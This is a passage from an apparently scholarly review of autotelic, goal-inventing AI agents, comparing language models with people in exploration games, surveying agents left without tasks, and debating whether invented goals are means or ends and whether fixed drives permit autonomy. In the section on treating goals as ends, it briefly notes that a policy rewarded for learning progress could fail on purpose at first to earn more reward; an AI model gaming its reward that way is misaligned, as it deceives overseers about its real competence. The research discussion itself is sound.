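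Gemini came closest to the human pattern. It did not differ significantly from people in how often it repeated a goal, chose a two-ingredient potion or cycled through all six. However, its goals were somewhat less varied than people's, and its runs were much more alike. Almost every run got nearly everything right in the test, while people's scores ranged widely. People also tended to test recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, so that they had to remember only their last attempt. They did this about 13 times per game on average, while Gemini did it fewer than four times.

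Centaur chose a fair variety of potions but learned little about them. Although it was trained to imitate participants in experiments, it was no better than the general models at reproducing how people explore and learn in this one.

On all measures combined, every model's runs were further from the most similar person than people were from one another. Some of the missing variety is unsurprising, because 50 runs of one model share the same weights, while 175 students differ in background and temperament. The comparison is still relevant to systems like OMNI, which would normally use one model to judge every task.

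### Changes to the prompt and the game

The researchers next asked Gemini, GPT-5 and Qwen3 to reason in up to 100 words before each choice. All three became more accurate in the free phase, but their goals did not all become more varied. GPT-5's accuracy reached 0.99 while its goal entropy fell to 0.04. Qwen3's entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73, equivalent to choosing evenly between about two potions, and its test score doubled to 0.38, so reasoning helped it explore. Gemini's entropy reached the human level, but it cycled through the potions more than twice as often as people did.

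Another prompt told these models to respond like a university student taking part in a study for course credit. GPT-5 and Qwen3 barely changed. Gemini became less like people in the number of cycles it completed, with about ten per game compared with two for people.

The differences might also have arisen because the models played a text game and people played a visual one. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 play the original game through a web browser. Its average accuracy was 0.27 in the free phase and 0.18 in the test, with a goal entropy of 0.30. It often repeated both the potion and the recipe, whether or not the recipe had worked. Its behaviour still differed from people's, although some of its errors may have come from difficulty with the screen. The study includes no model newer than GPT-5.4, and Gemini's results show how much models of similar age can differ, so later models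 may not share these habits.

A second game measured how strongly players hold on to a goal. They fill a net with crab, octopus or fish, and switching to a different animal empties the net. The offers change, so switching is sometimes worthwhile, but people tend to stick with the same animal for too long. Gemini and Qwen3 showed a similar bias, GPT-5 persisted even longer, and Centaur switched too readily. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each of those 10. The human data were public, so Gemini may have seen them during training. This game also gave players an overall aim, to score as many points as possible, so it tests commitment more than free choice.

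### Learning progress in people

Learning progress, the drive in CURIOUS and MAGELLAN, may also be what moves people from one goal to the next. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 382 people who played an online game, guessing which of two foods a monster liked. The monsters came from four families. Three families followed rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answers were random, so nobody could learn to predict them. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, the players freely chose which family to play in each of 250 more rounds. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the others no such aim.

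They then modelled how attractive each family was to a player at a given moment:

$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP.$$

Here $PC$ is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts, and $LP$ is the difference in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of that window. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ differ from person to person. For more than 70% of players in both groups, this model fitted better than models with only one of the two terms. People therefore responded to both their success rate and changes in it.

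Paying attention to progress also seemed to help. Among players whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly favoured families they often got wrong. The second group spent more of their time on the random family, where every guess was equally good. Players told to learn as much as possible also spent more of their turns on the random family (37%, compared with 23% for the others), although they learned more on average.

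In these results, the average weight people gave to learning progress was close to zero and varied widely from person to person, so some players moved towards progress while others moved away from it. A designer who gives a robot a fixed positive weight on learning progress is copying a tendency that only some people have.

Other experiments have also found that learning progress influences what people explore. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people stayed longer in an environment when they were making more progress there, and that expected progress and novelty both affected where they went next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 102 children, who guessed where characters were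 hiding in a touchscreen game. It is less clear which formula for learning progress people's choices follow. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for using the absolute value of progress, as CURIOUS does, and call for new experiments to separate the competing definitions.

Ordinary learning progress stays at zero until the first success, even if a player is getting closer to it. Someone who has tried nine of a potion's 12 recipes without success has only three left, and may know it. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to opening a combination lock by trial and error. In the 2024 experiment, they defined latent learning progress as

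$$LLP = 1 - \frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{recipes possible}}$$

until the first success, and 0 afterwards. Despite its name, this number falls as the player gets closer to the answer. It is 1 at the start and 0.25 after nine failures out of 12.

A model that combined latent progress with past performance best explained the choices of an estimated 63% of players, compared with 12% for a model that used ordinary learning progress instead. Another 22% fitted a version of the latent model that also included a preference for potions with related recipes. People tended to choose potions they had done badly on so far and that had few recipes remaining. They usually moved on after succeeding, whereas GPT-5 stayed with whatever had worked. Adding a general habit of repeating choices to the model didn't change the result.

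The researchers designed the game to separate the two kinds of progress, so it doesn't show that latent progress matters as much elsewhere. Latent progress requires a list of possible solutions that the player can work through, which many goals lack. It can also mislead, since an impossible potion would look more and more promising until the last recipe failed. The researchers suggest adding latent progress to autotelic agents, which could then detect progress before their first success.

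### Agents without a task

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, the agent had to come up with its own tasks rather than choose from a menu, as a potion player does. It used a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and could run code and read and write files. Over a series of runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, programs that checked for leap years, primes and palindromes, and several that checked for perfect and square numbers.

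The researchers attribute these choices to the model's training data, where such exercises are common. This is plausible, since the exercises are standard in programming courses, but the researchers didn't compare how often each task appears in the data with how often the agent chose it.

Some of the repetition came from gaps in the agent's saved memory. The agent was supposed to save a summary after each run, but it sometimes didn't record the task or saved only the result, and it would then propose the same task again. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to save the task, what it had done and the outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, the next task reflected this, but the effect soon disappeared because the agent didn't save the request. The agent's apparent preference for prime checkers may therefore be partly a result of these gaps.

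Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models the prompt "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each had a memory store and could message a human operator, but could not run code or browse the web. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and the agent's final note from one cycle carried over to the next.

In all six runs with GPT-5 and o3, the agents pursued projects. One o3 agent designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies, in which a "negative pheromone" marked bad routes, and wrote a program for the algorithm but had no way to run it. In all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, the agents explored philosophical questions about their own nature. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro either did the same or ran experiments on themselves. One Gemini agent, for example, wrongly predicted its first action in the next cycle. Only Grok 4 showed all three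 patterns.

These differences are striking, but each model had only three runs, and the settings allowed little random variation for most of the models, so repeated runs from the same prompt could be expected to resemble one another. The prompt also told each agent that it existed in cycles, kept private notes and had been designed for exploration. The agent had nothing else to examine, so it was an obvious subject for its own study.

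The operator may also have influenced what the agents chose to explore. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator mentioned seeing "what emerges" when an agent is free, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, whose nine runs all became introspective, sent the operator between five and eight messages per run on average, while GPT-5 and o3 sent fewer than three. Talking to the operator may have encouraged introspection, or introspective models may ask more questions. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the models' built-in biases, and he does not claim that the agents are self-aware.

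### Ten models in a public office

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) removed the operator and gave the agents four sets of files to work on. The files were built from public services, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plan, and their records contained unresolved problems. Nothing in the files changed unless the agent changed it, so the agent could not be reacting to a new message or deadline. Ten models each worked under four prompts. Three were open-ended, including "Do what you want", and the fourth asked for a summary of the files.

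In 1,800 runs with an open-ended prompt, 97% of the agents read the records, but only 19% produced a file or set themselves a task. About 80% had written nothing when they ran out of turns or time. In roughly a third of the runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. When asked for a summary, 86% of the agents produced something, though only half read the records.

How often a run produced something varied more between models than between prompts. Under the open-ended prompts, Gemma 3 12B never produced anything, while Apertus 8B produced something in 90% of its runs, but more than half of the Apertus runs produced only boilerplate, such as a file containing a generic greeting. The ten models ranked similarly in 1,000 earlier runs in a sandbox without these records (correlation 0.79). How readily a model produces something without being asked therefore seems fairly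 stable, at least across these two settings.

What Claude Sonnet 4 produces when left free depends on its surroundings. In Szeider's experiment, it spent its time examining itself. Given the public-service files, it typically read each document once. In about a third of those runs it produced something, usually a single summary, and then stopped. The other models may have been idle partly because of the set-up, since many were small and none had more than 50 turns. The agents that Cloos and colleagues put on a simulated island kept finding things to do, but they had been told that they were curious and easily bored. Voyager was likewise prompted to make diverse discoveries. Nobody has run the same models in the same world with and without such an instruction, so it is unclear how much of the activity comes from the wording.

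### Stable choices and owned goals

Making the same kind of choice in run after run is not enough to show that a model has a goal of its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the steadiest choice in the potion game, where its favourite was the first potion on the list in all 50 runs. The order of the list differed between versions of the game, so the favourite was not always the same potion. Claude had a stable habit of picking whatever came first, and it would probably have pursued a different goal if someone had reordered the list.

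Traces of training data in a goal don't settle whether the goal is the agent's own. A programmer who writes a prime checker for fun probably learned about prime checkers from a teacher, but few people would say the project belongs to the teacher. We can know where a goal came from without knowing how it relates to anything else the agent may value.

More relevant evidence would show whether an agent keeps a goal when the prompt changes and gives it up for a good reason. The fishing game comes closest, because it measures whether a player abandons a goal when a better one is available. Claude was extremely persistent in this game, but it also failed to try alternatives with the potions, so its persistence looks more like the same failure than commitment.

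## Are the invented goals means or ends?

Whether an agent keeps a goal depends partly on how its designers chose to handle mastered goals. The table compares how the main systems handle them and what components they use.

| System | Drive | Goal space | Success test | Who proposes goals | What happens to a mastered goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal GAN | Success rate between 10% and 90% | Positions on a floor | Distance to the target | A trained generator | The generator learns to avoid it, but a store of old goals still supplies it |
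| CURIOUS | Absolute learning progress | Hand-written modules | A hand-written check for each module | The designers | Practice falls to the random share |
| MAGELLAN | Absolute learning progress, as predicted by a language model | 25,000 pairs of instruction and scene | The rules of the game | The designers | Practice falls to the random share |
| IMAGINE | A word-swapping rule and an even split between known and imagined goals | Short sentences | A network trained on a partner's descriptions | The partner and the swapping rule | It stays on the list |
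| LMA3 | Prompts that ask for interesting or creative goals | Sentences about a kitchen | A language model that reads a log | The same language model | It can become a step in a longer goal |
| ELLM | Reward for matching a suggestion | Sentences about single actions | Similarity between caption and suggestion | A language model | It can earn reward again in the next episode |
| OMNI | Learning progress multiplied by a verdict on interest | A list of tasks | Fixed by the designers | The designers | Practice falls, and minor variants count as boring |
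| OMNI-EPIC | A request for learnable and interesting tasks | Environments written in Python | Code from a language model | A language model | It joins an archive that inspires later tasks |
| Voyager | A sentence that asks for diverse discoveries | Minecraft tasks that text can confirm | GPT-4 as critic | GPT-4 | Its program joins a library |
| SIMA 2 | A prompt that favours progress in the game | Tasks in 3D worlds | Gemini, scoring a video | Gemini | Practice can move to weaker skills |
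| Absolute Zero | Reward for problems that the solver seldom solves | Three kinds of Python problem | A Python interpreter | The model itself | It earns the proposer nothing |
| R-Zero | Reward for questions that split the solver's answers | Mathematics questions | A majority vote | A trained copy of the model | It earns the challenger nothing |

In every row, people decided before training what would make a goal worth having. The systems differ more in the last column. Most of them move practice away from a mastered goal, but IMAGINE doesn't, because its drive doesn't depend on success rates. "Grasp red cat" stays on its list no matter how often the agent has done it. In LMA3 and Voyager, a mastered goal can become a step towards another one.

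### The case for calling them means

An agent pursues an instrumental goal because reaching it serves a further goal, and a final goal for its own sake. The argument for calling the invented goals instrumental is that the system generates each one because it satisfies the drive and replaces it when it no longer does, which makes the goal a means of satisfying the drive.

Researchers often describe invented goals as means. Sigaud and colleagues call self-generated goals a means by which agents produce their own curricula, and describe goals as derived from intrinsic motivation. In the survey by Colas and colleagues, agents pursue their own goals as a way to explore, discover interactions and build a repertoire of skills.

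Goal GAN seems to fit the argument well. Suppose the ant reaches a spot near the bend in the maze on three of four attempts, so the spot gets the label 1. Some rounds later the ant reaches it every time, so the label changes to 0 and the generator learns to avoid the area. The ant can now reach the spot better than ever, but the spot becomes a goal again only when the generator proposes it by mistake or when it is drawn from the store of earlier goals that Florensa and colleagues kept to prevent forgetting.

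The store of old targets complicates the argument, though. The program draws from it uniformly, regardless of success rate, so the drive doesn't affect which old targets return. A mastered target has no value under the rule of intermediate difficulty, but it counts in full towards coverage, which Florensa and colleagues wanted to maximise, so they had a reason to keep training on targets that the drive would have excluded.

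The program also labels stored targets along with the new ones. If the ant starts to miss a stored target, that target's label can return to 1, and the generator will again produce targets near it.

### Whose means?

Calling a goal a means could be a claim about the designer, the selection rule or the agent. Each target in the maze serves the purpose of Florensa and colleagues, who wanted a robot that could walk anywhere on command. The selection rule favours a target because it serves the drive, and only while the success rate stays within the bounds. Whether the ant itself pursues the target as a means to anything is a separate question.

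An agent that pursues something as a means must represent the further end in some way, and its pursuit must depend on that end. A person taking a bus to the hospital will get off if they learn that it goes somewhere else. The ant cannot respond to the drive in this way. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ chooses an action $a$ from the state $s$ and the target $g$, and neither the target's label nor its success rate is an input. If someone changed the upper bound from 0.9 to 0.5 during an attempt, the ant would carry on as before. The change would affect only which targets it received in later rounds, and so what it learned from them.

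The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input either. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy, and once training is over, the program can stop calculating rewards and the ant will still walk to its targets. This is a reason to doubt that reward is the further end and that the ant walks to the target in order to earn the 1.

A defender of the instrumental view could define the agent more broadly, as Colas and colleagues did with Agent57. If the agent includes the generator, the labels and the discriminator, it does represent the drive in a loose sense, since the discriminator's scores reflect which targets satisfy the rule. It also adopts and drops targets accordingly. The instrumental description is reasonable for this larger agent, but it still doesn't apply to the policy inside it.

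In some designs, the drive does influence the part of the agent that acts. Steels's agents weigh the balance of challenge and skill when they choose each action. In Voyager, GPT-4 is given the ultimate goal of discovering diverse things and reasons in writing before it proposes a task. It could propose mining iron and state that iron tools would lead to new discoveries, which would make the iron a means in the ordinary sense. However, a separate call to GPT-4 writes the program that mines the iron, and that call is meant only to complete the task. In the island agents of Cloos and colleagues, a single model is told that it is curious and easily bored, chooses to go bowling and controls the body that bowls.

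Even then, the model may not act as it does because of the drive in the prompt. It might invent a bowling game because stories and games in its training data make that a likely thing to do on an island, whether or not the prompt describes it as curious.

### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

People can also choose a goal for one reason and pursue it for another. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) uses this difference to explain how someone could rationally choose a final end. He starts with three familiar kinds of end, using a two-mile run as his example. The run is a final end if a person runs just to be out running, and an instrumental end if they run for better health. It is a constitutive end if they run to get exercise, because running two miles is itself exercise.

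Schmidtz adds a fourth kind, the maieutic end (from the Greek word for midwifery), which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. In his example, a teenager called Kate wants to settle on a career and does so by deciding to become a surgeon. She may then pursue surgery for its own sake, even though she chose it to meet her goal of settling on a career.

Schmidtz argues that Kate can choose surgery as a means without pursuing it as a means, because her reasons for choosing it can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. Whether they do is a question about psychology. He describes a writer who develops a love of writing partly because it will help him get a university job. That writer could still want to write after he retired.

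The instrumental argument about autotelic agents rests on the same inference the critic makes, from the reason for selecting a goal to the reason for pursuing it. In Goal GAN and CURIOUS, separate parts of the program select and pursue goals, and only the part that selects them has access to the drive. The inference is at least tempting with people, because the same person does both.

A drive is something like a maieutic end, since the system satisfies it by acquiring other goals. But Kate stops pursuing her wish to settle on a career once she has one, and her reasons for continuing as a surgeon don't depend on that wish. Schmidtz compares such starting points to launching pads, which do their job by being left behind. Goal GAN keeps its drive throughout, applying the same rule in every round and dropping goals once the agent is good at them.

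Schmidtz's other categories also show a difference between drives. Under the rule of intermediate difficulty, a target satisfies the drive just by having the right success rate, much as a run already counts as exercise. A drive for learning progress is satisfied only if practice changes competence. Practicing a module in CURIOUS is therefore more like running for health, which may not make the runner healthier.

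### Why it helps to treat a goal as an end

A goal can be both instrumental and final. Schmidtz notes that a person might be healthier eating broccoli for its taste than for its health benefits, so there can be an instrumental reason to have a final end. Designers of autotelic agents have a similar reason to let the policy treat its current goal as an end, since a policy rewarded for learning progress could increase its reward by failing on purpose at first and then improving.

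In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Frankfurt (2009) begins with the familiar view that a means gets its value from an end outside itself. If that end is only a means to something else, its value is wholly instrumental too. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) imagines a person who wants everything only for the sake of something further. He argues that such a life could keep the person busy but would give no sense of genuine achievement. In *The Reasons of Love*, he adds that final ends are valuable partly because having them gives our other activities a point.

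Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, doubts that a life without final ends is possible on Frankfurt's own terms, because Frankfurt also holds that useful activity always has some intrinsic value. Moran adds that people can pursue a thing for its own sake without much commitment, as when someone plays tennis just to play but does so half-heartedly or loses interest. He concludes that Frankfurt needs a stronger kind of final end, closer to an overarching life goal.

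The ant's policy pursues a target without any further end, so the target is final in the weak sense. But nothing suggests that the ant cares about the target in Frankfurt's sense. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, he gives the example of someone who feels like flicking away a crumb but wouldn't mind if the wish disappeared. A person who cares about a goal wants to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it fades. When the program replaces the ant's target, the policy follows the new one.

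CURIOUS practised Pick and Place more after its skill had dropped because it was responding to the change in competence. This may seem closer to caring, but the program would have done the same for any other module and had no way to prefer keeping this particular goal. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, likewise uses desire and the will to distinguish valuing something for its own sake from valuing it for the sake of something else. On such a view, what an agent is disposed to do about a goal matters more than how the goal first arose.

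### Playing for the struggle

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which a person plays because winning matters to them, from striving play, in which a person temporarily takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Twister is an example of striving play. The fun is largely in falling over, but only if the players are really trying to stay up. Once the game is over, they no longer care about that goal.

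Goal GAN similarly selects goals for the practice they offer and drops them once success is certain. A striving player may likewise avoid a strategy guide because easy wins would remove the challenge. Schmidtz also quotes the philosopher Sarah Broadie's observation that people set up trivial ends for the satisfaction of achieving them correctly. In his account, most people simply find themselves wanting to be competent, which makes this desire a close human counterpart of competence-based motivation.

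But Florensa and colleagues valued the skill gained through practice, whereas a striving player values the struggle itself. In that respect, the ant's curriculum is more like practicing scales on a piano than playing Twister.

The player also has both aims at once and has to put the larger one out of mind while playing, whereas the ant's policy never has the larger aim. A language-model agent that has read about its own curiosity is closer to Nguyen's player, because its input can include both the drive and the current goal. It could therefore fail to become absorbed in the current goal, for instance by abandoning a bowling game halfway through because something else seemed more novel.

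### Motives that outlive their origin

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives can become independent of the needs they grew out of. One of his examples is a former sailor who longs for the sea. He may have come to love it while earning a living, but the longing remains even if he is now a wealthy banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages. Allport later distinguished self-sustaining habits from interests that have become part of a person's sense of self.

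One way to test whether an invented goal is a means or an end is to remove the intrinsic drive and see whether the agent still pursues the goal. If the goal was only a means of satisfying the drive, the agent should drop it. Similarly, someone who became a surgeon only for the prestige would have no reason to continue if she stopped caring about prestige.

For most autotelic agents, the test has to be applied separately to choosing goals and pursuing them. In the earlier example of CURIOUS with four modules, a mastered module that shows no progress gets 10% of the practice. Making all choices random removes the drive and gives every module 25%, so the agent practises the mastered one two and a half times as often. The goal persists only because the program now picks modules at random.

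The next table applies both parts of the test. "Measured" means an experiment covered the point at least approximately, and "inferred" means the answer follows from how the system works.

| System | If the drive no longer affects the choice of goals | If someone gives a goal directly to the part that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal GAN | Measured: targets still spread, but the ant learns more slowly | Measured: the ant goes to mastered targets that researchers set |
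| CURIOUS | Measured: the agent picks modules at random and wastes more practice on distractors | Measured: it attempts modules picked at random for its own tests |
| MAGELLAN | Measured: under uniform sampling, the agent learns less | Inferred: it attempts the goal, since the policy doesn't receive the progress estimate |
| IMAGINE | Measured: without the swapping rule, no imagined goals appear | Measured: it reaches 76% of test goals on average |
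| LMA3 | Inferred: goals follow the model's other habits and the examples in the prompt | Partly measured: its stored actions achieve 98% of goals that people wrote |
| ELLM | Inferred: habits learned from earlier rewards remain | Measured: agents could go on to learn tasks that researchers set |
| OMNI | Measured: without the verdicts, the agents do less well | Inferred: the agent attempts boring tasks too |
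| OMNI-EPIC | Measured: without the request for interest, tasks vary less | Inferred: each stored policy still performs its task |
| Voyager | Inferred: GPT-4 still proposes sensible Minecraft tasks | Measured: it completes all four tasks that people chose |
| SIMA 2 | Inferred: Gemini still proposes tasks that suit the scene | Measured: it follows people's instructions through the game |
| Absolute Zero | Measured: an untrained proposer still writes useful problems | Measured: the solver answers benchmark problems |
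| R-Zero | Measured: an untrained challenger still writes useful questions | Measured: the solver answers benchmark questions |

The right-hand column supports the view that the acting part does not pursue goals as means to the drive, because most of these systems will attempt a goal the drive would never have selected. But this is weak evidence that they are attached to their goals, since they will attempt other goals just as readily. The ant's policy receives only coordinates, so it can't distinguish a target the generator invented from one a researcher typed in.

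Most of the experiments in the left-hand column left out the drive, or part of it, from the beginning. An experiment matching Allport's sailor would instead remove the drive after it had already influenced the agent. The likely result depends on where the drive was.

If the drive is a sampling rule, as in CURIOUS, and it is removed, the agent stops favoring progress the next time it chooses a goal. It keeps the skills the drive helped it learn.

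When the reward trains the goal generator, more should remain after the reward is removed. If the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero were switched off after training, the proposer would probably keep writing difficult problems, because training had changed its weights. Goal GAN's generator, if frozen, would also keep producing its latest targets, even after the ant had mastered them all. These goals would persist without the drive, but more like a habit than like the sailor's love of the sea.

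The exploration training by Ye and colleagues provides some evidence that such effects last. Their agents kept exploring more widely in tests after training with the reward. However, the prompt still told them to explore, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without that instruction.

When the drive is a sentence in a prompt, a researcher can remove it without retraining the model. After an island agent had spent several hours building a bowling alley, the researcher could delete the file that describes it as curious and easily bored, but leave its notes. If the agent still returned to the alley when newer activities were available, the game would pass the persistence test. Because the model's weights never change, whatever made the goal persist would have to be in the notes, the surroundings or the model's original habits. The notes might describe bowling as something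 worth improving at, or only as a cure for boredom, and the researcher could change that description to see whether the agent still went back.

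## Does a fixed drive leave room for autonomy?

Goal autonomy means having goals that are one's own and not merely assigned by someone else. A goal can pass the persistence test without being autonomous in this sense. For example, a soldier may come to value guarding a gate for its own sake, even though an officer chose the gate. Some computer scientists have defined goal autonomy in ways that many autotelic agents satisfy, while some biologists and philosophers think no existing program comes close. They disagree partly about the systems and partly about what "autonomy" means.

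### Goals generated from motivations

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) counts an object as an agent when it serves a goal. A coffee cup is only an object until someone fills it, and then it is an agent because it serves that person's goal of storing coffee. Ordinary programs are agents in the same limited sense. The cup gets its goal from a person, and one agent can get its goal from another, but the chain has to start with something that generates goals instead of receiving them. Luck and d'Inverno call this an autonomous agent.

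An autonomous agent generates its goals from motivations. Unlike a motivation, a goal describes a state of the environment. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that can lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. The drive in CURIOUS, learning progress, fits this definition of a motivation well. It leads the program to choose positions on the table as goals, without specifying any position itself.

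Luck and d'Inverno give the example of a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. When its battery runs low, it drops the goal of fitting a tyre and generates the goal of recharging. They consider the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its situation and nobody imposes them. But they define "achievement" as fixing tyres onto cars, so the designer has made the robot's job one of its motivations. Their definition of autonomy therefore requires very little independence from the designer.

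The formal version of the definition is stricter because it requires motivations to determine the agent's actions as well as its goals. Steels's agents satisfy this directly, because they weigh challenge against skill when they choose an action. CURIOUS satisfies it only if the agent includes the program that selects modules and training data, since the policy that moves the arm never receives the measure of learning progress. IMAGINE is harder to classify because its word-swapping rule generates goals without ranking them, so the rule is hardly a desire or preference.

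*Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, allows an agent to have a fixed range of innate motivations whose strength can vary, as hunger does between meals. It also separates autonomy from independence, since an agent that needs help to reach a goal may still have generated the goal itself. On this account, a fixed drive makes autonomy possible, because an agent without any motivation would have to get its goals from someone else.

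### Adopting other people's goals

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and something or someone in particular. An agent can therefore be autonomous from its surroundings without being autonomous from other agents. The paper also distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. A delivery robot that plans its own route to an assigned address has executive autonomy, but it would need goals of its own to have motivational autonomy.

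An autonomous agent can still work for others. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, describes an agent as adopting another's goal if it comes to have the goal because it believes the other has it. His example is Adam Smith's baker, who helps provide other people's dinner because he gains from the sale. His condition for autonomy is that the agent adopts such goals only to serve goals it already has.

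The condition does not require a self-motivated agent to be selfish. Castelfranchi accepts that people occasionally adopt goals out of altruism. If a wish to help counts as one of the agent's own goals, the condition excludes only agents that adopt a goal without any motive. It still excludes the ant's policy in Goal GAN, because nothing in that policy could give it a reason to refuse a target.

Castelfranchi also describes a "double filter" against influence, one for beliefs and one for goals. Others can't change what the agent believes with promises or threats. They can change its goals only indirectly, for example by giving it credible information that makes a new goal seem useful. The filters don't guarantee a good choice. According to *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of related work by Conte and Castelfranchi, one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that is not in the second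 agent's interest.

IMAGINE has no such filter, since it stores as a goal every achievement its partner describes. This is closer to learning, which Castelfranchi lists separately from adoption among the origins of goals. It isn't adoption in his sense because the partner doesn't want anything.

In the same list, Castelfranchi groups evolved motives with a fixed set of engineered ones as goals that an agent has from the start. An order is different, because an agent can disobey it and needs a motive to follow it. The distinction matters for Voyager because its prompt asks GPT-4 to act as a mentor to a player whose ultimate goal is to discover diverse things. On a literal reading, GPT-4 adopts the player's goal, and its own motive, if it has one, is whatever its training gave it for following instructions. CURIOUS raises no such doubt, because its learning-progress rule is built into the program.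 A drive written as a formula may therefore belong to the agent more clearly than one given as an English instruction to explore.

### New purposes from an individual history

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) hold that every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer or, metaphorically, from nature. It counts as an agent because it develops new goals while pursuing the original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then try to crack any object it finds, including kinds it has never seen another monkey open.

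Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that an agent's past, abilities and surroundings all influence what it does, and that its actions change them in turn. Two monkeys with the same innate drives can therefore end up with different purposes. Someone who knows monkeys can predict roughly what either will do, but a precise prediction would require knowing everything that had happened to that monkey. A Mars rover does impressive things by itself, but people have decided whether and how it explores.

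CURIOUS satisfies part of this account. A robot's early luck partly determined what it practised, but the robot only chose among modules it was given, so it developed no new purposes. LMA3 comes closer, because its relabeler turns things the agent happened to do into goals that no researcher had listed. However, LMA3 had no initial task from which these goals could grow, so it fits the account only if a request for interesting goals counts as a given goal.

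Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not agents, because people still prescribed what the models should learn and how. They made a partial exception for the simulated townspeople that Park and others created in 2023, each of which stores a memory of its own past and uses it to make plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that these townspeople can count as genuine agents within the simulation, although they sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or invent events.

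The account depends on authenticity, which van Lier and Muñoz-Gil take to exclude outside manipulation and distortion. An individual history isn't enough to establish authenticity, because a person manipulated for years also has an individual history. The model provides no way to distinguish that history from an ordinary upbringing.

### Goals and staying in existence

*Autonomy: A Review and a Reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) distinguishes behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy. A robot has behavioural autonomy if it copes with its surroundings without continual help. Constitutive autonomy belongs to systems that produce and maintain themselves, as living cells do. A bacterium builds the membrane and enzymes it is made of, and it falls apart without food, so sugar matters to it regardless of what an observer thinks.

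This is the basis of the enactive view, which holds that a system must keep itself in existence to have goals of its own. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo argued that self-production is not enough. The organism must also respond to signs that it is nearing breakdown before it is too late. Otherwise it would only be alive or dead, and nothing could be better or worse for it while it was alive.

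By this standard, no system discussed so far has goals of its own. An ant that never reaches a target begins its next attempt with the same body. In Crafter, where Du and colleagues tested ELLM, the character can starve, but the policy that controls it continues into the next game and may even improve because of the death. Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot seems closer to meeting the standard because it looks after its own battery, but an empty battery only stops it, and someone can restart it.

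Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes the same contrast between organisms, which set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and algorithms, whose targets come from outside. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, add that no finite list contains all the uses of a screwdriver, because new uses depend on what an organism needs and what else is at hand. They argue that an algorithm can only work within possibilities its designers defined in advance, so it can't discover uses outside them.

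This argument is strong against CURIOUS, which can't form a goal outside its modules. It is weaker against LMA3, because nobody listed "waste food" before the relabeler wrote it, and English can describe uses of a screwdriver that nobody has thought of. The language model may have learned these possibilities from people, who discovered them by living, but the programmer who writes a prime checker for fun also got the idea from someone else.

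*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) replies to the claim that only living things have motives of their own because only they need to survive. It argues that a bacterium also just follows rules. Its internal state and the forces acting on it determine what it does, much as a program's state and instructions determine what the program does. The paper argues that if motives and meaning could arise from such organisms, they could also arise in software.

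This reply shows that following rules can't be what separates a program from a bacterium. But the enactive critics base the distinction on the fact that a bacterium soon dies if it stops acting. Botelho and colleagues suggest instead that things matter to a system when it recognises itself as having goals, limited abilities and an environment that can help or obstruct it. They built an agent that starts without knowing its goals and infers them by observing its own behaviour. They claim only a "cold" form of meaning for it, with information about what matters but no feeling. CURIOUS meets a small part of their condition, since it keeps an estimate of its own competence.

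The enactive account also has difficulty explaining some human goals. Mountaineers and hunger strikers pursue goals that endanger their survival, yet these seem to be among the clearest examples of goals people have made their own. Di Paolo answers that habits and ways of life can also sustain themselves and be at stake, much as a body can. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, a draft on the biological approach, acknowledges that the relation between self-maintenance and the autonomy of behaviour still needs clarification.

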